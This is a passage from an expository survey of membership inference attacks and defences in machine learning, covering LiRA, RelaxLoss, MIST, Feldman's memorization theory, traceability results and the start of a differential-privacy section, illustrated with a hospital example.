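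The gap does not explain all of the improvement. Mirroring alone widened it by almost three points, yet LiRA found less than a quarter as many members. (Mirroring alone also lowered test accuracy, but that may be a quirk of one training run, since adding mirroring to cutout raised test accuracy by five points.) Cutout barely changed the gap but halved LiRA's success. A likely reason is that a network trained on many versions of a picture is less likely to memorize the exact version the attacker holds.

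Early stopping was much less attractive. Rahmani and colleagues saved one network at six points during training and attacked each version. On the first version, LiRA found 0.1% of members, no more than guessing would, but test accuracy was only 67.4%, with a gap of 8.5 points. On the second, it found 0.16%, and test accuracy was 68.3%. By the end of training, test accuracy had reached 76.8% and LiRA found 18.28% of members. The gap was a poor guide to leakage later in training. Between the fourth version and the last, it shrank from 24.2 to 23.2 points, while the share of members LiRA found rose from 8.31% to 18.28%.

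Rahmani and colleagues compared over 1,000 models that had the same architecture and very similar training sets but were trained in different ways. LiRA's success rose with the gap, but it varied up to tenfold between models with the same gap, and up to a hundredfold between models with the same test accuracy. Among models with equal gaps, the more accurate ones tended to leak more. The loss gap gave a smoother trend, but it is hard to compare between models trained with different loss functions.

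Rahmani and colleagues conclude that the gap predicts vulnerability better than test accuracy does. Carlini and colleagues, by contrast, found hundredfold differences in vulnerability at the same gap. Rahmani and colleagues suspect that the earlier networks had trained on different records, some of which were easier to attack. The results may also differ because Carlini and colleagues compared networks of many sizes, while Rahmani and colleagues used only one. Even with a tenfold range, a hospital can learn little about its patients' exposure from the gap alone.

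#### A surprising result about reference models

An attacker using LiRA would normally want to train the reference models exactly as the owner trained the target. When the target used only the CIFAR policy, this improved LiRA's success by up to five times. But when the target used all four kinds of augmentation, the attack was weaker with reference models trained the same way than with conventionally trained ones.

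Rahmani and colleagues suggest two reasons. With so many random alterations, the attacker cannot reproduce the pictures the target trained on, and augmentation may also hide how hard each picture is to learn. They conclude that knowing the training procedure doesn't help an attacker against such a model.

An attacker who knows the training procedure can always ignore it, so this knowledge cannot weaken the best available attack. But copying the procedure to train reference models can work worse than training them conventionally. Heavy augmentation brings each record's "in" and "out" curves close together, and an attacker with a limited number of reference models may estimate the small difference badly. Conventional reference models memorize far more, so they may show more clearly which pictures a network is prone to memorize, even though their outputs are less like the target's. Using more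 reference models might reverse this result, as might querying the target with several augmented copies of each picture and combining the answers, which LiRA allows.

This affects how much to trust the 0.18% in the table, because Rahmani and colleagues don't say which kind of reference model produced it. If they used matched models, their later experiment implies that conventional ones would have found more members.

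### RelaxLoss

Augmentation requires knowing which changes to an input leave the correct answer unchanged, which is easy for photographs but much harder for patient records. *RelaxLoss* (Chen, Yu and Fritz, 2022) proposed keeping the training loss from falling too far, a method that works on any classifier.

1. The trainer chooses a target loss above zero.
2. While the average loss on the current batch of records is at or above the target, the trainer updates the network as usual.
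3. When the loss drops below the target, the trainer does one of two things, alternating between passes through the data. On one pass, the trainer takes a step in the opposite direction, which raises the loss.
4. On the next pass, the trainer keeps the network's current probability for the correct class and teaches it to spread the rest evenly over the wrong classes.

Step 4 protects accuracy by spreading the probability not given to the correct class evenly over the wrong classes. Suppose a network choosing between ten classes gives the correct class a probability of 40% and one wrong class 50%, so it predicts the wrong class. If it spreads the remaining 60% evenly over the nine wrong classes instead, each gets less than 7% and the network predicts the correct class. The loss is the same, because the correct class still has 40%.

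Chen and colleagues tested seven networks, choosing for each the target loss that gave the most protection without reducing test accuracy. CH-MNIST is a set of tissue images from patients with colorectal cancer. The last column shows the highest advantage of any attack whose reference models were also trained with RelaxLoss.

| Data and network | Test accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Half the remaining gap | Best advantage |
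|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 70.5 → 73.8 | 29.5 → 13.2 | 0.066 | 0.060 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 73.8 → 74.4 | 26.2 → 25.1 | 0.126 | 0.182 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 33.2 → 35.1 | 66.8 → 17.6 | 0.088 | 0.078 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-11 | 41.4 → 41.4 | 58.6 → 58.3 | 0.292 | 0.342 |
| CH-MNIST | 77.1 → 78.4 | 21.9 → 11.7 | 0.059 | 0.066 |
| Texas hospital records | 52.3 → 55.3 | 47.6 → 11.8 | 0.059 | 0.038 |
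| Shopping records | 89.1 → 89.1 | 10.9 → 10.7 | 0.054 | 0.060 |

RelaxLoss closed three quarters of the gap on the hospital records and raised test accuracy by three points, but it barely changed the gap on both VGG-11 networks and the shopping records.

Chen and colleagues' headline results look much better than the last column. When the attacker tuned each attack on undefended reference models, nearly every attack had about 50% accuracy, the same as guessing. That cannot be the real level of protection for VGG-11 on CIFAR-100, where a gap of 58.3 points lets the baseline attack reach 79% accuracy. Chen and colleagues explain part of the discrepancy. In some cases, the cut-off suited the defended network so poorly that the attack classified every record the same way.

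Even the adapted attacks were not always the strongest available. Chen and colleagues left out attacks that use only the predicted label because they considered them strictly weaker. But in three of the seven rows, half the remaining gap is larger than the best advantage they report, so the baseline attack would have done better. Since they trained their networks without augmentation by default, "no loss of accuracy" again means no loss from a modest starting accuracy.

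Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, retested RelaxLoss along with four other defences. They objected mainly that earlier tests averaged over all records. To show how much averaging hides, they used 20,000 undefended CIFAR-10 networks trained on random halves of the data. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified about 4% of members overall but succeeded 99.9% of the time on the most exposed image.

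Measuring one picture so precisely takes thousands of networks, so they tested the defences with a method that needs fewer. To imitate the most exposed records, they gave 500 pictures random wrong labels, or changed them in some other way where a defence called for it. For each defence, they trained 64 networks, included each of these pictures in half of them, and attacked each network using the other 63 as reference models. They also adapted LiRA to each defence.

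All five defences kept test accuracy at 88% or more, but none effectively protected the planted records. The original evaluations had underestimated the leak by about a factor of ten. At similar accuracy, differentially private training protected the records better than all five, even with too little noise for a meaningful guarantee. A mislabelled picture is an extreme case, but Aerni and colleagues found real mislabelled and ambiguous pictures among the most exposed records in CIFAR-10.

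### MIST

Most records need no special protection, because a network would classify them confidently whether or not it had trained on them. Reducing the network's confidence on every record therefore lowers accuracy unnecessarily. Li, Li and Ribeiro (2023) tried to reduce it only where membership makes a difference, using a method called membership-invariant subspace training (MIST).

1. The trainer splits the training set into a few parts, usually two to four, and makes a copy of the current network for each part.
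2. The trainer trains each copy on its own part.
3. For every record in a copy's part, the trainer compares the copy's probability for the correct answer with the average of the other copies' probabilities, and adjusts the copy to reduce the difference.
4. The trainer averages the weights of all the copies to get a single network, which starts the next pass.

If a patient's case is routine, the copy that trained on it might give the right treatment a probability of 95% and the others 93%, so step 3 changes almost nothing. If the case is unusual, the first copy might give it 95% and the others 30%, so step 3 sharply lowers the first copy's probability. The other copies stand in for a network that never trained on this patient, but imperfectly, because all the copies start each pass from a shared network that trained on the patient in earlier passes.

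MIST needs no validation set. Li and colleagues trained on 20,000 pictures and combined MIST with mix-up on the CIFAR data. Their strongest attack was usually one that alters the target picture to find versions on which the outputs of the "in" and "out" reference models differ most, then queries the target model with those versions. The table gives results for ResNet-18.

| Data and training | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | LiRA: members found (%) | Altered-picture attack: members found (%) |
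|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 99.9 | 86.3 | 13.6 | 2.4 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, mix-up and MMD | 96.3 | 86.9 | 9.5 | 1.2 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10, MIST | 88.0 | 86.3 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 100.0 | 53.0 | 47.0 | 10.5 | 35.4 |
| CIFAR-100, mix-up and MMD | 88.8 | 52.0 | 36.9 | 18.6 | 25.9 |
| CIFAR-100, MIST | 53.9 | 52.0 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 6.8 |

The 2021 defence did poorly at an FPR of 0.1%. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, it narrowed the gap by ten points, but LiRA found more members than it did without the defence. This increase may be specific to ResNet-18, since the defence reduced LiRA's success on the other two CIFAR-100 networks in the study. Even there, the reductions were far smaller than the earlier fall in average advantage would suggest.

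MIST narrowed the gap far more, to 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 with no loss of test accuracy. But the altered-picture attack still found 14 times as many members as guessing would. On CIFAR-100, where the gap was only 1.9 points, it found 68 times as many. Both attack results are much lower than with no defence.

MIST was less successful at closing the gap on non-image data. The gap fell from 12.8 to 7.6 points on the Texas hospital records and from 9.8 to 8.5 on the shopping records.

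The published version of *MIST* (Li, Li and Ribeiro, 2024) also examined the 1,000 most exposed pictures on AlexNet. On CIFAR-100, the undefended network classified all of them correctly, compared with 13% for the network trained with MIST and 8% for a network trained without those pictures. MIST therefore protects unusual records largely by not learning them. At an FPR of 1%, the best attack still found about 16% of the 1,000 pictures, down from 74%.

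Leaving out the 1,000 pictures did not protect the rest. The best attack found slightly more of the remaining members than it had found in the full training set, apparently because other pictures became the unusual ones. Test accuracy also fell from 30% to 28%.

In a test on AlexNet, MIST took a little under twice as long as ordinary training, and it has to keep several copies of the network. Like the 2021 defence, it trades accuracy gained from other techniques for a narrower gap. Li and colleagues point out that mix-up and weight-averaging raise test accuracy, which leaves room for a stronger penalty before accuracy drops below that of an ordinary network. A trainer who used those two techniques without the penalty would have a more accurate classifier and a wider gap.

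None of these defences brought the gap to zero at the original test accuracy. MIST came closest, with a gap of 1.7 points on CIFAR-10. That is too large to be explained by chance, which typically shifts a test accuracy measured on 10,000 pictures by about 0.3 points. Some methods narrowed the gap further but made the classifier much less accurate. In the same experiments, training against a simulated attacker left DenseNet, another image network, with a gap of 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 but cut its test accuracy from 88% to 28%.

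### One pass over very large data

Each network discussed so far trained on its records many times. Developers of large language models can have so much text that they train on most of it only about once, which changes what the gap measures.

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, so the loss gap is the natural measure. Each training step uses a new batch of text. Before the model trains on a batch, its loss on that batch is a fair estimate of its loss on any new text from the same source. If developers plot only these losses, they see no gap, however much the model later memorizes.

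The gap that concerns an attacker is the difference between the finished model's loss on text from the training set and its loss on fresh text. This gap should be small, because each passage contributed to only one of a great many updates, and later updates may have overwritten much of its effect. It need not be zero, and it may be larger for passages that appear more than once in the data or that came late in training. Narrowing the gap this way doesn't reduce test performance, because extra text improves the model's predictions as well as diluting each passage's influence. But it requires an enormous amount of data.

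*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) tested how well LiRA works on language models. Earlier researchers had mostly avoided the computation needed to train reference models, and their weaker attacks often did little better than guessing. It was therefore unclear whether the models leaked little or the attacks were poor. Hayes and colleagues trained reference models with the same design as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in sizes from 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They used more than 20 billion tokens of training text from C4, a large collection of web pages.

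LiRA had some success, so the earlier poor results were at least partly due to weak attacks. But in practical settings its AUC (the probability that it ranks a random member above a random non-member) stayed below 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. If a higher score always means that membership is more likely, an AUC of 0.7 allows an advantage of at most 0.2. For comparison, a simple loss attack had an AUC of 0.84 on Chen and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-10 network, and RelaxLoss at its stronger setting reduced this to 0.57.

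An attack with a low AUC, like one with low average accuracy, can still identify a few passages with near certainty. Hayes and colleagues also found that the relationship between attack success and related privacy measures was less simple than earlier work had suggested. Their largest model is far smaller than today's leading language models. Larger models can memorize more, but the leading models also train on far more text, so the result could change in either direction with scale.

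## Must an accurate model memorize some of its training data?

MIST narrowed the gap most among the defences that kept their test accuracy, and it protected unusual records largely by not learning them. Whether any method can do better depends on how much those records contribute to accuracy. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that for many natural kinds of data, a model has to memorize unusual records to be as accurate as possible, which makes some gap unavoidable.

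### The memorization score and the gap

Feldman's memorization score measures how much a model depends on having seen a particular example in order to get it right. For example i in a training set of n examples, the score is

mem(i) = P(right about i, trained on all n) − P(right about i, trained on the other n − 1)

The score uses probabilities because training involves randomness, such as in the starting weights. Suppose the hospital's classifier classifies a routine patient correctly 99% of the time when her file is in the training set and 98% of the time when it isn't. Her score is the difference, 0.01. For an unusual patient the figures might be 95% and 10%, which gives a score of 0.85.

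The baseline attack's advantage against one patient is half her score, just as its advantage over everyone is half the generalization gap. For the unusual patient, that advantage is 0.425.

Now average the score over the whole training set. The first terms average to the training accuracy. The second terms average to the leave-one-out accuracy, which the hospital could measure by retraining the classifier n times, each time leaving out one patient and testing on that patient. So

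average score = training accuracy − leave-one-out accuracy

A left-out patient is new to the classifier tested on her, so leave-one-out accuracy, averaged over random training sets, equals the test accuracy of a classifier trained on n − 1 patients. Removing one patient rarely changes test accuracy much, and Feldman puts the typical difference at less than 1/n. The expected average score is therefore almost exactly the expected generalization gap.

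Closing the gap means bringing the average score to zero, but individual scores can be negative. For example, a routine patient in the hospital's lookup table of wrong treatments has a score near −1. Such scores can cancel positive ones in the average without making anyone less exposed.

### Why rare cases are worth fitting

Feldman models data as a mixture of many subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for instance, include many species, seen from different angles and against different backgrounds. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare. The distribution has a long tail if the rare ones together make up a substantial share of the data.

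Suppose the hospital has 1,000 patients. Of these, 100 are each the only patient from their subpopulation; such a patient might have a rare tumour and an unusual history. Another 60 belong to subpopulations with two patients each, and the remaining 840 belong to subpopulations with at least three. There are ten possible treatments, and the classifier guesses the correct one 10% of the time for a subpopulation it has never seen.

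We can estimate how often new patients come from each kind of subpopulation by removing one of the 1,000 patients at random and treating that patient as new. There is a 10% chance that no one else from the same subpopulation remains, a 6% chance that exactly one other person does, since the 30 pairs contain 60 of the 1,000 patients, and an 84% chance that two or more do.

| Patients from the subpopulation in training | Training patients | Estimated share of new patients | Accuracy if the classifier fits everyone | Accuracy if it refuses the single cases |
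|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| One | 100 | 6% | 100% | 10% |
| Two or more | 900 | 84% | 100% | 100% |

A classifier that fits every training patient has a training accuracy of 100% and a test accuracy of about 91%, a gap of about 9 points. If it instead guesses the treatments of the 100 single cases, training accuracy falls to about 91%. But it also becomes less accurate on new patients who resemble one of those 100, so test accuracy falls by about 5.4 points to 85.6%. That still leaves a gap of about 5.4 points.

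The remaining gap comes from the pairs. If one patient is removed from a pair, the other becomes a single case, which the classifier does not fit. Each of the 60 paired patients now has a memorization score of about 0.9, so the gap is about 60 × 0.9/1,000 = 5.4%. If the classifier did not fit the pairs either, the groups of three would have the same problem. Similarly, when Li and colleagues left out the 1,000 most exposed pictures, others became exposed in their place.

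Feldman's theorem puts a price on each refusal:

expected error ≥ best achievable error + τ × (expected number of single examples the model gets wrong)

τ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. In the example, 100 subpopulations share an estimated 6% of new patients, so τ is 0.0006. The classifier gets 90 of the single cases wrong, which again gives 90 × 0.0006 = 5.4%. The best achievable error is the lowest any learner could reach with the same data, so the theorem applies even when that error is far from zero.

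Feldman also calculated the error for Zipf's distribution, in which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. If there are ten equally common classes, the lowest achievable error is about 15%, and a learner that only guesses on these single examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

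A learner would ideally fit only the single examples that are worth fitting, but one example doesn't show whether its subpopulation makes up one in a thousand future cases or one in a million. Feldman gives an extreme mixture with two possible labels, in which half the data comes from subpopulations of frequency 1/n and half from subpopulations of frequency 1/n². A learner that knew which were which could skip all the rarest ones and lose at most 1/n in accuracy. A learner that doesn't know, and gets half of its training set wrong, has accuracy more than 13 percentage points below the best achievable.

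The same reasoning applies to some mislabelled examples. If an example is the only one of its kind and its label is more likely to be right than any other, the learner does best to fit it, even though some such labels will be wrong. In a common subpopulation, the learner can use the other examples to detect a wrong label and should ignore that label.

### What the argument needs

The result depends on there being subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n. Suppose the hospital had the same 100 single cases but no pairs, with the other 900 patients all in larger groups. The estimated share of new patients from subpopulations seen once would be zero. Ignoring the single cases would close the gap by lowering training accuracy to 91% while leaving test accuracy at 91%. Feldman proves that ignoring single examples loses almost no test accuracy when no subpopulation has a frequency near 1/n, however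 many single examples there are.

Feldman also assumes that subpopulations don't overlap, that everyone in a subpopulation has the same label, and that the learner is given only the general spread of frequencies. A rare subpopulation's label must also be hard to infer from the rest of the data. This condition could fail for a hospital that starts from a model trained on public medical data, because that model may already label many of the hospital's rare cases correctly.

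The most important assumption for defences is what Feldman calls coupling, which means that a model that gets a training example wrong also tends to get similar new cases wrong. Feldman points out that the theorem would be false without it, because anyone can change a learner's answers on only its training points with almost no effect on test accuracy. Feldman shows that coupling holds for nearest-neighbour classifiers when subpopulations are tight clusters, and for certain linear classifiers in high dimensions, but for deep networks there is only an argument by analogy.

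A defence could try to break the coupling by making the model less confident on a patient's exact file while still letting it use what it learned from her on similar people. This would lower her memorization score, but her file would still affect the model's outputs on other inputs, and Long and colleagues looked for that kind of trace in their indirect attack.

The theorem also compares a learner with the best achievable accuracy, whereas Li and colleagues asked about keeping the accuracy of an ordinary network. These baselines differ when the ordinary network is inaccurate. Their undefended CIFAR-100 networks classified only 37% of test pictures correctly, and mix-up alone added 5.5 points. A network with that much room for improvement could lose accuracy on some rare cases and still be at least as accurate overall as before.

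### Do real networks benefit from memorizing?

Feldman and Zhang tested the argument on images in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). Computing the scores directly would mean retraining many times without each example, or millions of runs for 50,000 examples, so they took a shortcut similar to LiRA's use of reference models.

1. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, and 4,000 each on CIFAR-100 and MNIST. Each network trained on a random 70% of the training set.
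2. For each example, they found the share of networks that classified it correctly among those that had trained on it (about 1,400 of the 2,000 for ImageNet).
3. They subtracted the corresponding share among the networks that had not.

These scores estimate memorization when the model trains on 70% of the training set, which is probably a little higher than when it trains on the full set. On ImageNet, about 32% of the examples scored 0.3 or more. Examples scoring close to 0 looked typical of their class, while those close to 1 were a mixture of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled pictures.

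When Feldman and Zhang removed the most memorized 32% of ImageNet examples and retrained, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 points. Removing a random 32% lowered it by about 2.6 points. So the memorized examples contributed more to accuracy than average, even though they included the mislabelled ones.

This is fairly weak evidence that memorization is necessary. The difference is only 0.8 points. Deleting a picture also removes anything a network could have learned from it without memorizing the label, such as general features. And the retrained network could still memorize the remaining pictures, so the experiment didn't compare a network that memorizes with one that doesn't.

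Feldman and Zhang's other experiment tests the argument more directly. If a memorized example helps because it represents a rare subpopulation, removing it should reduce accuracy on a few similar test pictures and hardly any others. Using the same networks, they looked for pairs of training and test pictures from the same class in which the training picture had a score of at least 0.25 and including it raised the test picture's chance of correct classification by at least 0.15.

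They found 1,641 such pairs on ImageNet and 1,015 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 pairs involved 888 test pictures, nearly 9% of the test set, and 774 of these depended on a single training picture. Removing the training pictures in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 test pictures fell from 72% to 45%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost.

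Some of this benefit is an artefact of how the data was collected. The strongest pairs, with an influence above 0.4, were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same session, and CIFAR-100 has many of these. A hospital would see a similar effect if one of a patient's two admissions were in the training data and the other in the test data. But more than 80% of the pairs had an influence below 0.4, and most of those were different photographs of similar-looking things. On MNIST, which has little variety and thousands of examples of each digit, there were only 35 pairs and memorization mattered much less, as the theory predicts.

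Feldman and Zhang also tried to save computation by training one CIFAR-100 network on the full training set and then retraining only its last layer on random subsets. This method gave just 38 examples memorization scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. The earlier layers had already trained on every picture, so leaving a picture out of the last layer's training hardly changed the network's accuracy on it. A hospital that replaced only the last layer of its classifier would therefore remove little of what the network had memorized.

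The evidence for text is similar. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) approximated the memorization score without retraining. On SST-2, a set of film-review excerpts labelled positive or negative, removing the most memorized 30% of examples lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 points for removing a random 30%.

Memorized examples may also help with test cases that don't closely resemble any one of them. In *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) proved that a linear model can learn features that appear only once in training and then make good predictions for new combinations of them. They also trained small networks to add up the values of three images, some of which appeared only once in training. Networks that memorized could handle unseen combinations if they processed each image separately. Networks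 did much worse when a heavy penalty on large weights kept them from memorizing, though such a penalty may also interfere with other learning.

#### A network that memorized less and did better

Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, found evidence to the contrary. They gave every training picture an extra, randomly chosen label and attached a small layer to predict it from the network's internal features. A random label has nothing to do with what a picture shows, so the layer can succeed only if the features identify individual pictures. On an ImageNet network, it reached about 70% accuracy. They then penalized the network whenever the layer succeeded.

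With the right penalty, the ImageNet network's training accuracy fell and its test accuracy rose by 1.5 points to 68.5%, which narrowed the gap. On CIFAR-100, the same method left training accuracy unchanged and lowered test accuracy, even with small penalties. Becker and colleagues suggest that memorization helps when a dataset has too few examples of each kind of picture.

The CIFAR-100 result also shows that the random-label measure differs from Feldman's. The network became worse at telling individual pictures apart, yet its gap widened, which means its average memorization score by Feldman's definition rose. On ImageNet the gap and the random-label measure fell together, so that network had been memorizing more than was useful for accuracy. This shows that part of a network's gap can be unnecessary, and that a trainer can sometimes remove that part and gain accuracy. It doesn't contradict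 Feldman's theorem, since 67% is a modest starting accuracy for ImageNet.

Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, object that existing work groups unusual but valid examples with errors, although memorizing errors has few benefits. Feldman would answer that a learner can't distinguish the two from a single example. But a doctor reading the file often could, so a hospital could keep its model from memorizing errors by correcting or removing them before training.

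### How much of a record must the model contain?

The memorization score concerns only labels. A model could in principle learn the right treatment for a rare case while keeping very little of the patient's file. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, describe tasks where this is impossible.

In one of these tasks, each record is a list of d yes-or-no entries, and the learner has to identify which subpopulation a new record belongs to. Each subpopulation has a small set of fixed entries, and the rest are random. With many examples of a subpopulation, the learner can identify the fixed entries and discard the rest. With only one example, it can't tell which entries are fixed, so it has to keep most of the record. For example, if only one patient in the training data has a rare disease and her file has 1,000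 entries, the model may store her shoe size along with her symptoms.

Brown and colleagues prove that any learning algorithm with close to the best achievable error on these tasks must store an amount of information about its sample proportional to nd, the total size of the data. This amount excludes anything the model reveals about the population in general. For some tasks, the model must store a constant fraction of the training records almost completely. The proof assumes that subpopulations are independent of one another, which isn't true of real images and texts. It also doesn't give an efficient way to extract the records, although Brown and colleagues did recover some from simple classifiers trained on artificial data.

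An accurate learner can memorize less when it has more examples of a cluster. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, studied the simpler problem of telling members of one cluster from background data. When the clusters follow a normal distribution, an accurate learner with n examples of the cluster must store on the order of d/n bits of excess information about them. For the yes-or-no task of Brown and colleagues, the requirement falls much faster, roughly as d/4ⁿ. If d is 10,000, then ignoring constants and logarithms, ten examples reduce the requirement from about 10,000 bits to about 1,000 in the first problem, and five examples reduce it to about ten in the second.

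Simple learners nearly reach these minimums when n is not too large compared with d, so the bounds can't be improved much. More data is therefore the only way to reduce memorization in these problems without losing accuracy. This fits the CIFAR-100 experiments, where tripling the training data made the best attack much weaker.

### Must training records be traceable?

A model could contain many bits of information about its training set without letting anyone test for membership. In *On the Dichotomy Between Privacy and Traceability in ℓp Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Voitovych, Haghifam and colleagues (2025) study membership directly by giving a tester the trained model and one record. The learner is traceable for m records if some tester flags at least m of the n training records on average, while flagging fresh records with only a small chosen probability.

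They study problems in which the loss is a convex function of the parameters, so every local minimum is a global minimum. A learner's excess risk, α, is the amount by which its average loss on the population exceeds that of the best possible parameters. In Euclidean geometry, the number of examples needed to achieve an excess risk of α is proportional to 1/α².

For some problems of this kind, every learner whose excess risk α is below a certain threshold is traceable for a number of records proportional to 1/α². The number of records needed to reach that risk is also proportional to 1/α², so a learner that uses no more data than it needs exposes a constant fraction of its training set. Up to a logarithmic factor, the threshold is the lowest excess risk achievable with differential privacy, and above it some learners expose no records. The exposed fraction could be well under half, though,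 so the theorem doesn't rule out an accurate learner that keeps most of its records untraceable.

*A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (Levi and Dagan, 2026) shows how a membership test can be used to recover training records. An attacker who has a list of every record that could be in the training set tests each one and keeps those that pass. With 1,000 training records and a 1% allowance for failure, the construction uses a list of 100 million candidates. The test's false-positive rate must be around one in ten billion to keep the output free of records that were never in the training set.

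They show that tests this strict exist for a convex problem, and that an attacker can efficiently search even an exponentially long list of candidates by grouping them into categories. So for every learner that is accurate on all distributions, there is some distribution on which the attacker recovers a constant fraction of the training records. But the attacker in this theorem designs the distribution and knows its parameters, which is much more than an outsider would know about a hospital's patients.

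### A model that is only an average

In these traceability results, the tester has the model's parameters. Yueksel (2026), in *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information*, asked what an accurate learner's losses must reveal. This version of the membership game uses n pairs of records from the same population, and a coin toss decides which record of each pair goes into the training set. The attacker sees only the difference between the model's losses on the two records in each pair. The result of each toss is one hidden bit.

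The simplest learner in the theorem outputs the average of its training records. Each record z is a list of d numbers, all equal to +1/√d or −1/√d, so that every record has length 1 as a vector. The model is also a vector, θ, and its loss on a record is

loss(θ, z) = ½‖θ‖² − ⟨θ, z⟩

where ⟨θ, z⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The training average has the lowest possible average loss on the training set. Suppose the signs in the population are fair coin tosses, with n = 1,000 training records and d = 64,000 numbers in each.

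1. The first part of the loss, ½‖θ‖², is the same for every record, so only ⟨θ, z⟩ can reveal membership.
2. If z is a member, it makes up 1/n of the average, and its product with itself is 1. This contributes 1/n, or 0.001, to ⟨θ, z⟩. A non-member gets no such contribution, so the loss gap is about 0.001.
3. The other training records also contribute. Each one's product with z is random, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. Averaged over about 1,000 records, these products have a standard deviation of 1/√(nd), or 0.000125.
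4. The difference between the losses of a pair contains two such random terms, so its standard deviation is √2 × 0.000125, or about 0.00018.

The member's loss is therefore lower than the non-member's by 0.001 on average, more than five times the noise. An attacker who picks the record with the lower loss will be wrong about once in a hundred million pairs. An attacker who instead judges each record separately, using a cut-off halfway between the two average losses, would misclassify about one record in 30,000.

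The attacker's advantage is almost 1/2, the maximum, even though the loss gap is only 0.001 and losses in this problem can differ by more than 1 between records. The learner leaks membership because a record's small contribution to the average matches the record in all 64,000 entries, and these matches add up, while the effects of other records mostly cancel. The learner doesn't overfit in any ordinary sense, and unlike the one Yeom and colleagues constructed, it wasn't designed to leak.

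The result depends heavily on d. If each of the 1,000 records held only 100 numbers, the loss gap would still be about 0.001, but the noise in a pair's difference would rise to about 0.0045, so the attacker would pick the right record only about 59% of the time.

#### From the average to every accurate learner

Yueksel proves that all accurate learners behave in much the same way for a class of linear models, including logistic regression with a standard penalty on large weights. If a learner achieves a given excess risk on every distribution in a certain family, n is about the smallest sample size that allows this, and d is at least proportional to n, then on some distribution in the family the loss differences reveal a constant fraction of a bit per pair. The loss gap of any learner in this class is at most proportional to 1/√n, so membership can still be inferred even as the gap shrinks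 towards zero.

Adding noise to the losses helps only if there is enough of it. With noise of standard deviation τ, the information an attacker can get in the worst case is proportional to

n / (1 + (τ/ε)²)

Noise equal to the excess risk leaves a constant fraction of a bit of information per pair, while noise ten times larger cuts that information by a factor of about 100. For the training average, ε is 1/(2n), or 0.0005 in the example. Rounding the reported losses to two decimal places would hide most of the difference, but only from attackers who can't compute the losses themselves. Yueksel also shows that the information in the weights doesn't determine how much survives such noise.

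In simulations with d = 64n and training sets of 50 to 3,000 records, Yueksel measured leakage of 0.89 to 0.92 bits per pair. Members and non-members were harder to separate than in the worked example, where separation was nearly perfect, because the simulated populations were slightly tilted. Some records were more typical than others, which affected their losses whether or not they were members. Logistic regression leaked about as much as the simple average.

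### Where the theorems stop applying

These lower bounds concern the worst distribution in a family. A learner that is accurate across the whole family must leak on some member of it. Accuracy on one known distribution doesn't force a leak, because a learner could ignore its data and always output the best model for that distribution. Yueksel's bound also holds on average over a particular random choice of distribution, so the bad cases aren't isolated exceptions. But this choice favours distributions with almost no pattern to learn, while hospital records have a good deal.

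Yueksel's theorem also assumes that the sample is about as small as the target accuracy allows. A learner with 100 times as many records as it needs could train on a random 1%, leaving the other 99% of the people unexposed. The condition on dimension can't be relaxed much either, because Yueksel proves that d must be at least proportional to n/log n for the losses to reveal a constant fraction of a bit per pair.

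Classification can also be much safer than convex optimization. Voitovych and colleagues show that accurately learning any class of rules with VC dimension D need not expose more than about D log² n of the n training records. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. It is 1 for rules of the form "give the drug if the blood pressure is above t". If D is 10 and n is a million, the bound is about 1,900 records, or 0.2% of the training set, ignoring a constant factor. Some of these classes are impossible to learn with differential privacy, which gives a formal guarantee for every record, but can still be learned accurately while leaving nearly all records untraceable.

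This doesn't help much with large neural networks. Feldman notes that standard networks can reach over 90% training accuracy on ImageNet with completely random labels, which suggests a VC dimension comparable to the size of the training set or larger. The bound then allows every record to be traceable. Feldman's argument applies when the possible labelling rules are so varied, because the common cases then don't determine how to label the rare ones. A hospital that chooses treatments by a short list of blood-test thresholds could expose very few of its patients. But if the right treatment for a rare tumour can be learned only from the one patient who had it, an accurate classifier has to depend on that patient's record.

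## What does differential privacy guarantee, and what does it cost?

Differential privacy (DP) limits how much a trained model can depend on any one record, including the record of the only patient with a rare tumour. Suppose two training sets, S and S′, differ in one patient's file. A training method T, which must involve some randomness, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set K of possible models,

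P(T(S) ∈ K) ≤ e^ε × P(T(S′) ∈ K) + δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, changing one record can make any result at most about 11% more likely. δ, the amount by which a probability may exceed the limit set by ε, should be far below 1/n, where n is the number of records. Otherwise the definition allows absurd methods, such as publishing one patient's record chosen at random, which satisfies it with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n.

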